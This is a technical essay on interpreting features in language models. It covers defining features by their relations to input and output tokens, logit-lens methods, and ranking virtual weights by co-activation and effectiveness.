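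These definitions might seem circular, since what makes $h$ the feature it is depends on $f$ and $g$, which are just as unfamiliar. An interpreter could define the features circularly, with $f$ as the feature that feeds $h$ alongside $g$, and $h$ as the feature that $f$ and $g$ feed. Those definitions would be of little use to someone who didn't already know one of the features. Lewis discusses a pair with the same fault, in which red is the surface property that typically causes the experience of red, and the experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause.

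Lewis's definition of $h$ isn't circular because $f$, $g$ and $h$ don't appear to the right of the equals sign, where there are only variables, tokens, numbers and kinds of connection, all of which the interpreter already understands. The interpreter searches for all three features at once, so they don't need to identify $f$ before looking for $h$. This is like solving $x + y = 5$ and $x - y = 1$, where each equation contains both unknowns but the pair has one solution. Lewis called defining several terms together this way a "package deal".

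Suppose a search of the dictionary finds that features 812, 95 and 3,077, in that order, are the only triple that fits the formula. Then $h$ is feature 3,077. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* has a similar example, in which a theory describes a machine's internal states only by how inputs move it from one state to another and what outputs result. Engineers later learn how the machine works inside and find mechanical states that follow the same rules. If no other states do, it follows by logic alone that the states in the theory are the mechanical ones, so nobody has to assume this for the sake of a simpler theory.

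### A template for real features

The toy formula has five parts that an interpreter can fill in for a real feature:

| Part | What to fill in | In the toy network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown nodes | One variable for each unnamed feature | $x$, $y$, $z$ |
| Known relations | The kind, direction, sign and size of each connection, and any threshold | Two weights of 2, the rule for $z$, and a positive effect on C |
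| Anchors | Input and output tokens that fix the ends | A, B and C |
| Tolerances | How far each number may vary, and how many relations may fail | None so far |
| Uniqueness | The set of features within which only one $n$-tuple should fit | All features in the network |

**Nodes.** In logic, two variables can stand for the same thing. In another network, one feature that both tokens excite with weight 2 could fill the blanks for both $x$ and $y$. If only A were present, that feature would have strength 2, the formula would count it twice, and $z$ would fire at 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. So the description should state that the features are different.

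The formula has to specify the kind of each relation, because a fixed weight, an influence on one prompt and a co-activation are separate claims. It also has to include the absence of a connection wherever that absence matters. For example, "A excites $x$ with weight 2" is still true if fifty other tokens excite $x$, but then $z$ could fire on B together with any of the fifty.

The template doesn't determine which of a feature's thousands of connections to include. Papineau (1996) argues that no sharp line separates the assumptions that define a theoretical term from the rest, but that this imprecision normally doesn't affect what the term refers to. For features, one can test this by checking whether a short list and a long list of relations pick out the same features. The interpreter has to decide which list is the real definition only if they pick out different ones. Lewis noted that a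 stronger theory has less risk of fitting several things but more risk of fitting nothing.

Relations among unknowns can leave too many possibilities open. Lewis found that a theory that only relates each color to its matching experience fits red and the experience of red just as well as green and the experience of green. Adding more colors in the same way increases the number of possibilities, because one can match the names to the colors in any order. To distinguish the colors, the theory needs examples, such as that blood is red. Relations such as "orange is a reddish yellow" can identify other colors only after examples have fixed some of them.

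In the toy network, the tokens A and B are example anchors. If the formula required only that one token excites $x$ and another excites $y$, then both $(f, g, h)$ and $(g, f, h)$ would satisfy it. The third member would be $h$ either way, so a description can identify some of its features without identifying the others. Anchors in a real model take more work, because the interpreter has to trace paths between features and tokens through the model's layers.

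**Tolerances.** A measured weight will rarely be exactly 2, so without tolerances the formula would fit almost nothing. But if the tolerances are too wide, the formula also fits features with a different role. If every number in the toy network may vary by 5%, including the weights of 1 from $f$ and $g$ to $h$, then $h$ still fires only when both tokens are present. At 20%, one token can contribute as much as 2.4 × 1.2 = 2.88, which exceeds a threshold of 2.4, so the formula also fits a feature that fires on A alone. It also fits a feature that never fires, because both tokens together may contribute as little as 2.56 when the threshold is 3.6. It therefore makes sense to decide which behavior must be preserved and choose tolerances that preserve it.

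The weights also depend on how features are scaled. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and offset while halving its decoder vector leaves its contribution to the model unchanged, but doubles its incoming weights and halves its outgoing weights. Weights are comparable only if all features follow the same scaling convention, such as decoder vectors of length one.

Some relations may turn out to be false. For everyday psychology, Lewis suggested requiring only most of the commonly accepted claims to hold, so that a few errors would not matter. He also allowed for some claims to be mandatory. Similarly, a feature's description can require the threshold that makes $h$ respond only to A and B together, for example, and also require at least eight of ten further connections.

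The uniqueness claim has to cover the $n$-tuple as a whole. Lewis warns in a footnote that putting "there is exactly one" in front of each variable separately gives a different result. For example, if one feature drives a single other feature and another drives two, then "exactly one feature drives exactly one other" is true, although three pairs of features fit "$x$ drives $y$". The claim also needs a stated range, since a triple may be the only one that fits in certain layers but not in the whole dictionary. If a second triple fits, the interpreter has to add relations or settle for describing a group of features.

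For the toy network, the completed template is: "Among all the features in the network, there is exactly one ordered triple of different features $(x, y, z)$ that meets the following conditions, with each stated weight and threshold accurate to within 5%":

- Token A excites $x$ with weight 2, and no other token excites $x$ with a weight above 0.1.
- Token B excites $y$ with weight 2, and no other token excites $y$ with a weight above 0.1.
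- Feature $z$ has strength $\max(0,\, x + y - 3)$ and takes no input from anything else.
- Feature $z$ raises the logit of C.

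## Fixing the ends of the description with input and output tokens

The formula for the toy network picks out one triple of features because it also contains A, B and C, which an interpreter can identify without knowing anything about the features. In a real language model, the input and output tokens play the same role. Each model comes with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens using a numbered list. The list has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 and about 256,000 for Gemma 2. Anyone can look up an entry and read the characters it stands for without a theory of how the model works, and no later discovery about the features can change what those characters are.

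Tokens can therefore serve as Carnap's observation terms or Lewis's "old" terms, and they are a safer basis for describing a feature than the labels of its neighbors.

### Computing what excites a feature and what it promotes

At the bottom of the network, the residual stream at a token $t$ holds little more than the token's embedding $\mathbf{w}_t$. Further up, it equals $\mathbf{w}_t + \mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is everything that the layers in between have added. If we ignore normalization for now, the number that a transcoder feature compares with zero is

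$$\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_t + \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{r} + c_i .$$

The term $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_t$ is the token's direct contribution, and it depends only on trained weights. If the embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row per token, the product $W_E\,\mathbf{e}_i$ gives this contribution for every token in the vocabulary at once. Dunefsky and colleagues call the result a *de-embedding*. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". All are endings of European surnames, which suggested that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

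The output end works the same way. A feature with strength $a_i$ adds $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the stream, and the logit of an output token $v$ is the dot product of the final stream with the token's row $\mathbf{u}_v$ of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The feature's direct effect on the logit is therefore $a_i(\mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$, and $W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$ gives the effect on every token's logit per unit of strength. For a cross-layer transcoder, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the sum of the feature's decoder vectors, since they all write to the same stream.

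For example, a model could have a three-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of four tokens, and a feature with the encoder vector $\mathbf{e} = (1, 1, -1)$, the offset $-2$ and the decoder vector $\mathbf{d} = (0, 1, 2)$.

| Token | Embedding | Direct contribution to the feature | Unembedding row | Effect of the feature on the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | (1, 0, −1) | −2 |
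| Kong | (1, 0, 2) | −1 | (0, 2, 1) | 4 |
| King | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| the | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |

"Hong" contributes 3 and the offset subtracts 2, so the feature fires with strength 1. It adds 4 to the logit of "Kong" and 1 to the logit of "King". The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so this difference of 3 multiplies the odds of "Kong" over "King" by $e^3$, or about 20. In the notation of the Ramsey sentence, "Hong" excites $x$ with weight 3, and $x$ raises "Kong" with weight 4.

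"King" contributes only 1, which is not enough to make the feature fire. If an earlier layer has added $\mathbf{r} = (0.5, 1, 0)$ to the stream at "King", this contributes another 1.5, and the feature fires with strength 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. The token scores give only each token's share of the input, so a complete description must also cover what the rest of the network adds.

### The logit lens and its corrections

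The output calculation comes from the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, ranking tokens by how strongly the model would predict them if it stopped there. The output anchor is the logit lens applied to one feature's decoder vector instead of the whole stream.

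According to *QLENS* (2025), the logit lens works well on GPT-2 but loses effectiveness in other model families. It often gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, and intermediate layers may represent information in different coordinates from the final one. The *tuned lens* corrects for both by learning a translation for each layer $\ell$. It computes $W_U(A_\ell\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream and $A_\ell$ and $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ are trained so that the predictions match the model's final ones. This training target makes the tuned lens less useful for finding out what a layer is doing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) objects that it mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, and that it skips intermediate computation even more than the logit lens does.

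*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the translation from the model's own later layers. It measures how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final stream, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$, so the corrected output list for a feature would be $W_U J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The lens finds meaningful words in earlier layers than the logit lens can, but its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and it covers only concepts that fit in one token. It may not work on every model, since *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on that older model.

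Unlike the plain product $W_U\mathbf{d}_i$, a fitted lens depends on a corpus. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, although they were applied to identical activations. Two lenses fitted on the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts at that layer. So "this feature promotes *dog*" could be true under one lens and false under the other, and a description that relies on a fitted lens has to state which text the lens was fitted on.

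The two lenses disagree partly because they rank different but related tokens first. He and colleagues also split the rows of the unembedding matrix into a separate set of sparse features, which related tokens can share. At one layer, the same shared feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on up to 78% of prompts. A group of related tokens, including translations, is therefore a more stable reference point than the top-ranked token alone.

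### How well token lists describe features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored descriptions with an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers boost the feature while the model that contains it generates text, then do the same with two random features. A judge model has to pick which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

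Descriptions based on activating examples did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, with gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. On Gemma-2, combining the two kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. These results are good evidence that the two ends carry different information. They are weaker evidence about the token lists themselves, because a language model turned each list into a phrase before the test, and the scores were sensitive to how the researchers prompted it.

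Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, didn't use the explaining model. Their method, WeightLens, starts from the de-embedding of a transcoder feature and keeps only the tokens whose scores are above the rest by 4 or 4.5 standard deviations, depending on the model. It then adds candidate tokens from earlier features that have unusually large weights into the feature. Finally, it runs the model on the candidates and discards any that don't activate the feature, because a large weight alone doesn't establish that a token can activate it.

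At least one token survived for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On a sample of about 250 features per layer, the resulting descriptions were generally better than example-based ones at predicting inputs that would activate the feature, but worse on *purity*, which measures whether the feature fires mainly on inputs that fit the description. A token list can therefore be correct and still leave out much of what activates the feature. For features that got no list, example-based descriptions also scored poorly.

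To test the output end, Liu and Deng took features with a coherent list of promoted tokens and ablated each one on a prompt where it fired strongly. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a feature of similar size without a coherent list, at the same position, changed that logit by at most 0.13. Ablation can't test the input list, because removing what a feature writes doesn't show what made it fire. Testing the input list requires presenting the token and checking whether the feature fires, as WeightLens does.

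### Where the anchors weaken

Input and output tokens are least useful for describing features in the middle of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent lists of output tokens become more common with depth, while Liu and Deng found that coherent lists of input tokens are common in the first layers and almost absent after about a third of the model. The two shares cross at layer 11 of 32, where both are below 1%. Golimblevskaia and colleagues saw a similar drop in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but not in GPT-2. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most features responded to specific patterns in the context, and few were activated by any single token alone.

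A middle-layer feature is connected to tokens through other features or through attention, which can bring in contributions from distant tokens. Its description then needs variables for the features in between. The formula "'Hong' excites $x$, and $x$ excites $y$" links $y$ to a token through one intermediate feature, and each extra step adds another unknown to find and another weight to get right.

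Comparing the two ends can also mislead in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as Gemma-2 does. In these models, if a feature's encoder and decoder vectors point the same way, its two token lists are identical. In SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Seeing "cold" and "frozen" on both lists should therefore not count as two independent pieces of evidence. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and its encoder and decoder vectors are less alike.

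Normalization changes the size of every contribution. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model typically divides the stream by a measure of its overall length, which depends on everything in it. If the divisor is 2 when the toy feature reads "Hong", the contribution of 3 shrinks to 1.5, and the feature no longer fires. The order of promoted tokens is more reliable, because at the output the same divisor applies to all of them (any fixed rescaling of single dimensions can be included in the matrix). The strength of the promotion is less reliable, since a divisor of 2 would raise the odds of "Kong" over "King" by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20. Liu and Deng tested the effect of normalization on related scores, which measure how features take part in attention, and found average correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 between the rankings with and without it. A description should therefore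 give anchor weights as rankings or broad ranges unless the interpreter has measured the divisor on real text.

Position can also make input weights misleading. Some models, including GPT-2, add a vector for the token's place in the text to its embedding, so every feature also has a weight from each position. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature in a one-layer model that fires strongly only on line breaks. Its largest positive input weights come from positions. The line break's own weight is one of many weak ones, while other whitespace tokens, on which the feature fires weakly, have the strongest negative weights. These weights could mislead an interpreter into thinking that the feature tracks position, because they leave out position's effect through attention. The two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount that doesn't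 decide when the feature fires, so they can only be interpreted together. Some large token weights also never matter on real text.

Some tokens are unreliable for describing a feature because they hardly appeared in the model's training text. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that was a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, caused bizarre answers in later models that used the same vocabulary. The likely cause is that the name was common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the models. A model learns little about a token that almost never occurs in training, so the token's dot product with an encoder vector is largely accidental. Leaving very rare tokens out of the ranking avoids most of the problem.

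Other tokens appear on the lists of too many features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a token whose output embedding aligns with many features doesn't help to describe any one of them. In a Ramsey sentence, such a token adds a true condition that excludes almost no candidate features. One remedy is to choose tokens by mutual information, which measures how much information a token carries about the feature.

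Even a well-trained token can be ambiguous. The unembedding matrix has one row for "bug", whether the text is about insects or software. He et al. tested whether the shared features behind a row could separate such senses. On Qwen3.5-2B, they chose eight features for each sense of 20 ambiguous words and assigned new sentences to the sense whose features contributed most. Accuracy averaged across senses was about 90%, compared with 41% when they chose the features using shuffled labels. So describing a feature as promoting *bug*, *crash* and *debug* fixes the sense fairly well, which "promotes *bug*" alone does not.

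### How many steps lie between tokens and outputs

How much these problems matter depends partly on how far a typical feature is from the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues measured this distance with attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. Each graph runs from the embeddings of the prompt's tokens to the output logits. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also run from token embeddings to logits, in models that take images as well as text.

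To compute an average path length, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection's influence and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it. Suppose an output gets half its input directly from a token and half from a feature, which gets all its input from tokens. Half of the influence travels one step and half travels two, so the average is 1.5.

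In a full graph, the rescaled connections form a matrix $A$, and the entries of $A^k$ add up all paths of exactly $k$ steps. If $p_k$ is the total strength of such paths from the token embeddings to the output, the average length is

$$\bar{k} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

On one prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features and 3.7 for transcoders trained one layer at a time. A two-step path passes through one feature, so influence passed through an average of about 1.3 and 2.7 features, respectively. The cross-layer transcoder also gave shorter paths across a larger set of ordinary text prompts. When attention moves information between positions, this doesn't count as a separate step, because the graph includes it in the connection between two nodes.

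An average path length describes only the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens. Some influence instead begins at *error nodes*, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. On a different example prompt, the share that traced back to tokens was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with the per-layer ones. A description built from the cross-layer dictionary therefore tends to need fewer unknown features between the input and output tokens and to leave less of the computation unexplained.

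### What the tokens are anchored to

Anchoring a feature to the tokens "Paris" and "Seine" connects it to two strings of letters, not to a city or a river. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this general difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would find each symbol defined by more unknown symbols, and would never connect any of them to something other than symbols.

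Harnad's solution was that some words must get their meaning from a learned ability to pick out their instances through the senses. Other words can then get their meaning from descriptions that use these words. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify the first zebra they see.

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), by Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues, examines how many words would have to be grounded directly. It treats dictionaries as graphs, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. The researchers repeatedly removed every word that defined no other remaining word, until no such words were left. The remaining words, which they called the kernel, made up about 10% of the dictionary. These words still define one another in circles, so the researchers looked for the smallest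 set of words whose removal breaks every circle. A reader who already knows that set can work out all the other words from their definitions. The set contained about 1% of the dictionary, or around 500 words for a dictionary of 50,000. Each dictionary has a huge number of such sets, so no particular list of words is essential.

These figures are a lower limit under generous assumptions. Dictionary definitions are often loose, and someone who had only read the definition of "cello" might not recognize the sound of one. But if the figures are even roughly right, most of a vocabulary can get its meaning from definitions, and only a small set of words has to be connected to the world some other way.

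Features have an advantage over dictionary words because the graph of which features excite which has no cycles, since influence within one pass runs only forward. Known input tokens and positions are enough to specify what the first layer's features respond to, those features help to specify the next layer's, and so on. Apart from the reconstruction errors, the whole dictionary of features can therefore be specified starting from the tokens, though this leaves open how the tokens relate to the world.

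One reply is that predicting text already narrows that gap. People write about a world with a definite structure, and a model that predicts their sentences well has to reproduce some of that structure. For example, a map could help a model predict the many statements in text about how far apart cities are and which roads join them, and there is evidence that models have something like a map. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that a linear function of Llama-2's activations could estimate the latitude and longitude of places, including places not used to fit the function.

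The reply is persuasive because very few assignments of city names to places would make all those statements true. But even with a full table of distances, a flat map could still be rotated or flipped over. Fixing its orientation requires the actual locations of a few cities, and three that don't lie on one line are enough. Gurnee and Tegmark supplied this information themselves when they fitted their function to real coordinates. Like the dictionary studies, this case suggests that a description with many internal relations needs far fewer outside connections, but still needs some.

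Other kinds of model have different anchors. An image classifier receives pixel values. In a photograph, these values are not the objects themselves, but they depend on light from those objects rather than on anyone's description of them. An interpreter can draw what a first-layer feature responds to as a small picture of edges or colors. Image patches have no fixed vocabulary, so an interpreter can't rank a complete list of them as with tokens. The output anchors are usually category names that people chose.

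In game-playing models, the gap between the inputs and outputs and what they represent can almost disappear. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, receives the position on the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its 60 tokens name the squares where a player can place a disc. A token such as "C4" is still a label, but the sequence of moves and the rules of Othello determine the entire board. If a feature is thought to fire exactly when the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move, an interpreter can work out from the tokens alone when it should fire.

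## Ranking a feature's connections by weight and by use

A middle-layer feature connects to the input and output tokens mostly through other features, so its description has to include some of these neighbors. A large dictionary has millions of them, and a readable description has room for perhaps a few dozen. Many strong connections have no effect on real text, so connection strength alone is not a reliable way to choose which neighbors to include.

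### Why almost every pair of features is connected

Researchers call the fixed weight between two transcoder features, $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$, their *virtual weight*. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, so its virtual weight adds up everything it has written before the later feature reads:

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_i}^{\ell_j-1} \mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_j .$$

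Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers at which the two features read, and $\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector that feature $i$ uses for layer $\ell$.

A virtual weight is zero only if the decoder and encoder vectors are at right angles, and a 256-dimensional space has at most 256 directions that are all at right angles to each other. The dot product of two random unit vectors in that space is typically about 1/16 in size. Among 4,096 such vectors, the one that best matches a given encoder vector would have a dot product of about 0.22 by chance. Trained vectors aren't random, but just as many of them share the same 256 dimensions.

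*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains how this crowding produces connections that serve no purpose. Suppose a network has to copy three features through a two-dimensional space. If it places them 120 degrees apart, each has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two, because three directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane. The −0.5 weights are *interference weights*, virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

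Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a larger toy network from different random starting points. The network represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. An interpreter could find most of this network's useful weights by size. This is harder in real models. In an earlier study of a small language model, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, had useful weights and apparent interference weights of similar size.

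### Large weights that never matter

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in a "say a game name" feature from their 18-layer model. A few of its largest virtual weights made sense, such as those connecting it to another "say a game name" feature and to an ultimate frisbee feature, but many of the others had no clear relation to games.

To check whether this feature was typical, they took 1,000 features and recorded which connected pairs ever fired together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together in this sample. Some of these pairs might fire together on other text, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it. This test is less informative for negative weights, because a strong negative weight can prevent two features from firing together.

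A stricter cut-off on weight doesn't solve the problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep a connection only if its weight is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. The transcoder for one layer of Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 features. If their weights into a later feature followed a normal distribution, about 22 would pass this cut-off by chance. One feature in that model fires on insects that live on plants, and its strongest connections include a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

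Running the model on the suspected tokens removes many such connections, but it can also remove real ones. Another feature fires on code that uses the plotting library matplotlib and has a large weight from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". The connection looks sensible, but neither word activates the matplotlib feature on its own. The weight may be interference, or it may matter only when the surrounding text is code.

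### Taking account of how often two features fire together

Ameisen and colleagues instead rescale each virtual weight by how the two features behave on a large corpus. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is the average contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$, counting only tokens on which $j$ fires:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

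The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all tokens in the corpus, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main subject, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which $j$ fires strongly. This is *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

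The fraction is the average strength of feature $i$ when feature $j$ fires, with strong firings of $j$ counting for more.

For example, suppose feature $T$ fires with strength 2 on 1,000 tokens out of a million. Feature $R$ has a virtual weight of 0.9 into $T$ but fires on 2 of those 1,000 tokens. Feature $S$ has a virtual weight of 0.2 but fires on 600 of them. $R$ and $S$ both have strength 3 whenever they fire.

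| | $R$ | $S$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual weight into $T$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tokens on which it fires with $T$ | 2 | 600 |
| ERA | 0.0000054 | 0.00036 |
| Average strength when $T$ fires | 0.006 | 1.8 |
| TWERA | 0.0054 | 0.36 |

Ranking by virtual weight puts $R$ first by a factor of 4.5, whereas both ERA and TWERA put $S$ first by a factor of about 67. ERA and TWERA differ more when one feature has several possible targets. If $T$ fired ten times as often but $S$ accompanied it just as reliably, the ERA of their connection would be ten times larger and the TWERA would stay the same. ERA therefore favors common targets, which can hide a feature's connections to rare but more specific targets.

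When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The other game-name feature and the frisbee feature stayed on the list, and many unrelated features dropped off.

### Testing the weights of a tiny language model

A list that looks more sensible may still leave out connections that matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, examines what individual weights do in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added back the transcoder's error, and wrote out every virtual weight among tokens, positions, features and logits, including the weights that act through attention. Each of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions connects directly to every logit, which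 alone gives about 21 million weights. Each of the four attention heads adds several more sets, for a total of about 331 million weights.

A one-layer model is also useful because many of its virtual weights connect an input token directly to an output token, so a badly chosen feature can't explain interference in those weights.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. The score estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source of strength $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, it is

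$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the model gives token $j$ a probability near 0 or 1. With a source of strength 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.08. The smaller weight scores 400 times as high because its token's probability is much further from 0.

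*Helpfulness* is the average change in the model's prediction loss when researchers remove the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For a weight to a logit, the change on one token of text is

$$\Delta = \log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j = t),$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. When $w$ is positive, the first term is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for other tokens. The second term is positive but applies only when $j$ is the correct token. A positive weight to a token that never comes next is therefore always harmful.

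Given most of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model usually override it. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible capitalized endings.

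A feature's largest weights can be informative or misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these are all helpful. But a feature that fires mainly on word endings in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script tokens down, though some harmful weights remain near the top alongside helpful ones.

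Effectiveness also helps explain when the line-break feature fires, which its large positional weights don't show. Its most effective and helpful weights come from the line break and from other whitespace tokens, and the weights from those other tokens are negative. In code, attention to tokens such as "public" sends the feature a similar amount of input at line breaks and at other whitespace. The negative weights cancel that input at the other whitespace tokens, so the feature fires at line breaks. An interpreter who kept only the largest positive weights would miss this cancellation.

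### How many weights the model needs

Across the whole model, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each kind was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss.

Most virtual weights can be removed without much damage. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The trained model's loss is 3.38, while guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens gives 8.32. At every level of pruning, removing weights by effectiveness did far less damage than removing them by size.

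Even so, 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, far more than the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, which is close to the original model's parameter count, performance suffered badly. They also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens each, and 47.6% had a positive average. Some of those averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but excluding them still leaves tens of percent with a positive average.

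The benefit is concentrated in far fewer weights than this count. About 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, would account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% would account for 99%. However, these estimates come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

Turner and colleagues think so many weights remain because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word tend to precede tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, writing this rule token by token takes a million weights, and every one of them may be helpful. A single intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" would need only 1,000 weights coming in and 1,000 going out. No ranking of the million weights can produce those 2,000. The transcoder could also be improved, since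 several of its features respond to unrelated things.

Another approach is to train a dictionary to have few connections. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained dictionaries for a six-layer model together with a mask that removes most virtual weights, so that each feature depends on a limited set of earlier features, whatever the input. Reconstruction got worse as the number of connections fell, and many features stopped firing, though this also happened without the mask. Drori examined a version with about 100 connections per feature and doubted that it was much more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary. Part of the difficulty is that a dictionary may contain separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, so a later feature needs a connection to each when one "animal" feature would do.

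### Problems with ranking by use

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA depends on the corpus. Two features that fire together in legal documents but not in fiction will have a strong connection in one corpus and a weak one in the other. A description that uses TWERA should therefore name the corpus. Connections with low scores can also matter on unusual inputs. Interference weights are real parts of the network, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An interpreter who wants to know how a feature could misbehave shouldn't discard these weights.

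Ameisen and colleagues also found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores, and concluded that the method does more than filter out interference. In the example above, a third feature with a weight of only 0.01 into $T$ that fires with strength 50 on every token would have a TWERA of 0.5, ahead of $S$. Its contribution is real, but it is the same whether or not $T$ fires, so it works like a change to $T$'s threshold and gives no information about when $T$ fires. One way to catch such cases is to compare a feature's average strength when $T$ fires with its average over the whole corpus.

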